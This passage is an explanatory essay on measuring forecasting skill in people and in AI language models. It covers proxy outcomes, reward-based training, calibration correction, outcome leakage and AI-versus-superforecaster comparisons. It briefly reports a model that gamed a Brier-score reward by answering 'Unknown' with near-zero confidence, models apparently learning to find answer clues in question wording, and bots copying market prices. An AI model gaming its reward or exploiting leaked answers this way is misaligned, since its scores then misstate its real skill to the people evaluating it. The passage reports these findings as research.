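These correlations would probably be lower among serious candidates for a forecasting job, who differ less in ability than the people in the studies. If test scores and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.67, the correlation among the top 10% on the test is only about 0.35. Candidates could also practise the problems, which might raise their scores without making them better forecasters.

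### Early results for people

Selectors can use early results as proxy outcomes. A grant maker might ask each researcher's supervisor for a rating after one year, then check whether researchers with high interview ratings also got high first-year ratings.

Suppose interview ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the quality of someone's work ten years later, and first-year ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with it. If the errors in the first-year ratings are unrelated to the interview ratings, the two sets of ratings will correlate at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A grant maker would need about 85 people and ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.3. Detecting the correlation of 0.15 with the same probability would take only one year, but about 346 people.

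Errors that the interviewer and the supervisor share, such as a weakness for confident talkers, cause a more serious problem, because a larger group doesn't remove them. Suppose the interview ratings correlate at *a* with first-year ratings, which correlate at *b* with later work. The correlation between interview ratings and later work can then be anything within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

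If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the range runs from −0.59 to 0.99. So agreement between the interviewer and the supervisor can't by itself show that the interviewer is any good.

Early results can also favour people who work on quick projects. A researcher who spends three years on a hard problem may have published nothing when a colleague already has two minor papers. Even early results measured in the same units as the final outcome can change a lot, as the interim returns of venture capital funds do.

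A foundation that has kept old first-year ratings can compare them with what the people rated have done since. With 50 people and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 0.2 either way. The comparison would help the foundation decide which early results to trust, unless the field or the applicants had changed too much.

### How long the checks have lasted

Researchers have compared several of these substitutes with real outcomes, but mostly over short periods. Witkowski and colleagues' questions closed within about ten months. Karger and colleagues' online experiment covered less than four weeks, and their ranking of COVID-19 policies can't be checked directly against an outcome. The forecasting questions used to validate the cognitive tests were also short-term. None of this evidence shows that people with good test or proxy scores will make better forecasts about events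 25 years away.

Researchers could run a longer check with the forecasts from 1997, by seeing whether the people who were closest to the group's average at the time turned out to be the most accurate by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues found that the average beat most individual forecasters, and tended to beat a larger share of them over longer periods, so it might work well as a proxy for the outcomes. But with 34 forecasters and so few events, the result could only be suggestive. More of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will allow a check over eight years with a larger group.

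## AI forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers can give an AI language model thousands of forecasting questions that have already resolved and score every answer immediately. The model won't know the outcomes if its training data end before the events took place, whereas people who practise on old questions often remember how they turned out.

Developers use these outcomes to train the model, to correct its probabilities with a curve fitted to past results, or to revise its instructions and search tools.

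### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model from July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events as of several dates, which gave 3,965 tasks, and in each task it could read only news published by the forecast date. Those dates were all between August 2025 and February 2026, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

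In each training step, the model forecasts the same question several times as of the same date. The forecasts differ because chance affects its searches and reasoning. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from it. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the searches and reasoning behind forecasts with above-average rewards more likely, and those behind the others less likely.

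Suppose the model makes four forecasts of an event whose true chance is 70%. The table shows each forecast's reward after subtracting the average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

If the event happens, this step favours the overconfident forecast of 90%. But each step changes the weights very little, and over many similar events the 70% forecast gains most. People in cue-learning experiments, by contrast, tended to drop a good rule after one failure.

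Many training programs also divide the rewards by their spread within the group. In this example the spread is almost twice as large when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for false confidence, and the forecast that earns the most reward rises from 70% to about 81%. Ye and colleagues left this step out. When they put it back, the forecasts became too extreme, although the answer the model rated most likely was right about as often.

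The model was tested on 230 later events from the same source and on 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. The Brier scores add up the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome for every possible answer, so they are higher than ordinary yes-or-no Brier scores.

| | Brier score, 230 events | Favourite answer right | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 0.771 | 23% | 0.680 |
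| Before training | 0.731 | 42% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 51% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training | 0.624 | 50% | 0.497 |

Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so easier questions can't explain the improvement. People can't retake a test this way because they remember their answers.

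To find out what training had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models. The articles found after training improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It was still 0.035 better without articles, so more than half of that advantage may come from general habits, such as giving less extreme probabilities, rather than from better reading.

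The reward also has to encourage useful answers. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model on about 52,000 questions that other AI models had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to give an answer and its confidence. Rewarding only correct answers left it poorly calibrated. When the reward was a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess with low confidence received very little reward. Adding the two rewards together cut that share to about 4% and gave the best results.

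The better calibration transferred to tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, although the training questions were about news. But training only on open-ended questions did not help with yes-or-no questions. When Ye and colleagues applied this training method to GLM-4.5-Air, its FutureX score improved to 0.583, but its score on the 230 events worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. They suggest that a model learns to search less when it is trained on articles chosen for it.

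### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its forecasts with a curve fitted to its past results. The usual curve, called Platt scaling, turns a probability *p* into a new one, *p*′:

log(*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The developer chooses the *a* and *b* that would have given the best scores on resolved questions. *b* will be below 1 if the model was overconfident and above 1 if it was too cautious. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. The formula that turned a crowd's 70% into 84% uses *b* = 2.

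Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots. On forecasts from two seasons, this correction improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gain on yes-or-no questions is similar to what people gained from the Good Judgment Project's course, and the correction requires almost no resources.

The curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Like any fixed correction, it can make the probabilities of several candidates add up to more than 100%, and the developer would then have to scale them down.

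Comparisons are fair only if both sides get the correction. In a 2024 test by Phan and colleagues on 177 Metaculus questions, an AI system scored 0.0999 before the correction and 0.0934 after it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, but its forecasts were not corrected.

Nobody seems to have shown whether changing a model's weights improves calibration more than this correction, which takes much less computing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two methods using the same data, model and computing budget.

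### How outcomes leak

A test on old questions doesn't reliably measure forecasting skill if the model can find out the answers. The outcome may be in its training data, the wording of the question or a search result. Restricting a search by date isn't enough, because news sites update old articles and a search engine may rank pages using information from after that date.

Leaked answers can also spoil training. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, although they had told the AI question writer to avoid this. A model trained on 30,000 questions from before they removed these leaks became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for clues in the wording.

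Storing web pages before questions resolve keeps a model's searches from revealing the answers. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the company FutureSearch used 1,417 questions from October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. Models can search only these pages, so they all have the same evidence, which is roughly what a forecaster could have read in October 2025.

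Using stored pages doesn't remove information the model already learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, seemed to have information about these questions that nobody had in October. The safest test uses questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions as they resolve. Its developers saved a version of the model after each of eight days and tested all eight versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day.

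### Revising the procedure

Developers can also use outcomes to improve how a model does its research. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes doing this with a newer set of 1,907 resolved questions with stored pages. When developers change a prompt or a search tool, they run the new system on all the questions and compare it with the old one, question by question. A run takes hours and costs about $2,000, whereas a live tournament would take months.

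The company's own system leads the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The large set of questions keeps that margin small, which helps developers check whether a change that improves one model also improves others. Switching to its maker's software tools improved one model's score by 0.009, but the same kind of switch made no significant difference to another's. Developers who had tested only the first model would have paid more for every model without improving them all.

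Developers who keep the changes that score best on a set of resolved questions will gradually fit their system to how those questions happened to turn out. FutureSearch therefore treats live tournaments as the final test.

The results on the earlier 1,417 questions show again that a well-calibrated model can be poor at discrimination. Liptay and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated of four models but had the worst Brier score, 0.165, because it was the worst at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.131. The company's own system, which combined methods such as averaging repeated forecasts and correcting them with past results, scored about 0.011 better than Opus on the questions that both completed.

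### Are AI forecasters as good as the best people?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. A test comparing the accuracy of the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not show that the two were equally good. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depended on statistical adjustments for different questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

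Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with a snapshot. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while their usual method relies on discussion and updating. The Good Judgment Project's results support this objection, since teams did better than individuals. The institute used the superforecasters' median forecast, which captures the benefit of averaging but not of discussion.

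Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters can see an earlier price or crowd forecast. One model's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price shown. None was clearly more accurate after correction for the number of tests.

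Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Both scored better than a forecaster who simply copied that price, so copying it can't fully explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, beat the market by 0.017. But their score on these questions depends on only 57 outcomes, and the margin of error is about as large as their lead, so the human standard is uncertain.

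Metaculus makes a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table shows the average score per question for a team of top bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
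| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row, which follows from those two figures, includes leads of about six points for either side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.26 points, Metaculus would need more than a thousand times as many questions.

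In spring 2025, the professionals outperformed the bots by so much that the 93 questions both teams answered were enough to show the professionals were better. A year later, 99 shared questions were not enough to show which team was better. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Tournaments therefore become less useful for ranking the best forecasters as those forecasters get closer in skill.

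The top ten bots were much better than bots in general. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

### What people can copy

An AI system's main advantage is the amount of work it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week's research in half an hour. At 15 minutes a forecast, the 3,965 tasks used to train GLM-4.5-Air would take a person almost 1,000 hours, and the model attempted each task several times. A person also can't forecast the same question repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts, or make thousands of tiny corrections to how they weigh evidence.

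People can still practise on more cases than their own work provides, as Shell's geologists did. A grant maker could save each application exactly as the interviewers saw it, along with the later results. New interviewers could then rate dozens of old applicants in a week and learn how each one turned out. They would need cases they had never heard of, with famous names removed, since people too can remember an outcome instead of predicting it.

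Organisations can also fit a curve to people's past errors and use it to correct their probabilities, whether or not those people learn anything. One grant maker's twenty outcomes are too few to fit such a curve, so a foundation would have to pool the forecasts of many grant makers.

Clean records make it easier to tell mistakes from bad luck. Liptay and colleagues asked expert forecasters to examine 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts. Some were its least accurate, and others were those that the company's better system had beaten by the widest margin, which suggests that evidence for a better forecast was available. The experts found serious errors of judgement in only 24 of the 130, such as taking a union leader's threat of a long strike at face value. A foundation could similarly compare the notes two interviewers wrote on the same applicant before anyone knew the result.

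The training methods still need outcomes. The AI systems learned mostly from public events that resolved within weeks or months. Even a system that learns faster would not know how a rejected applicant would have done with a grant, and stored applications become less useful if the field changes before the results are known.
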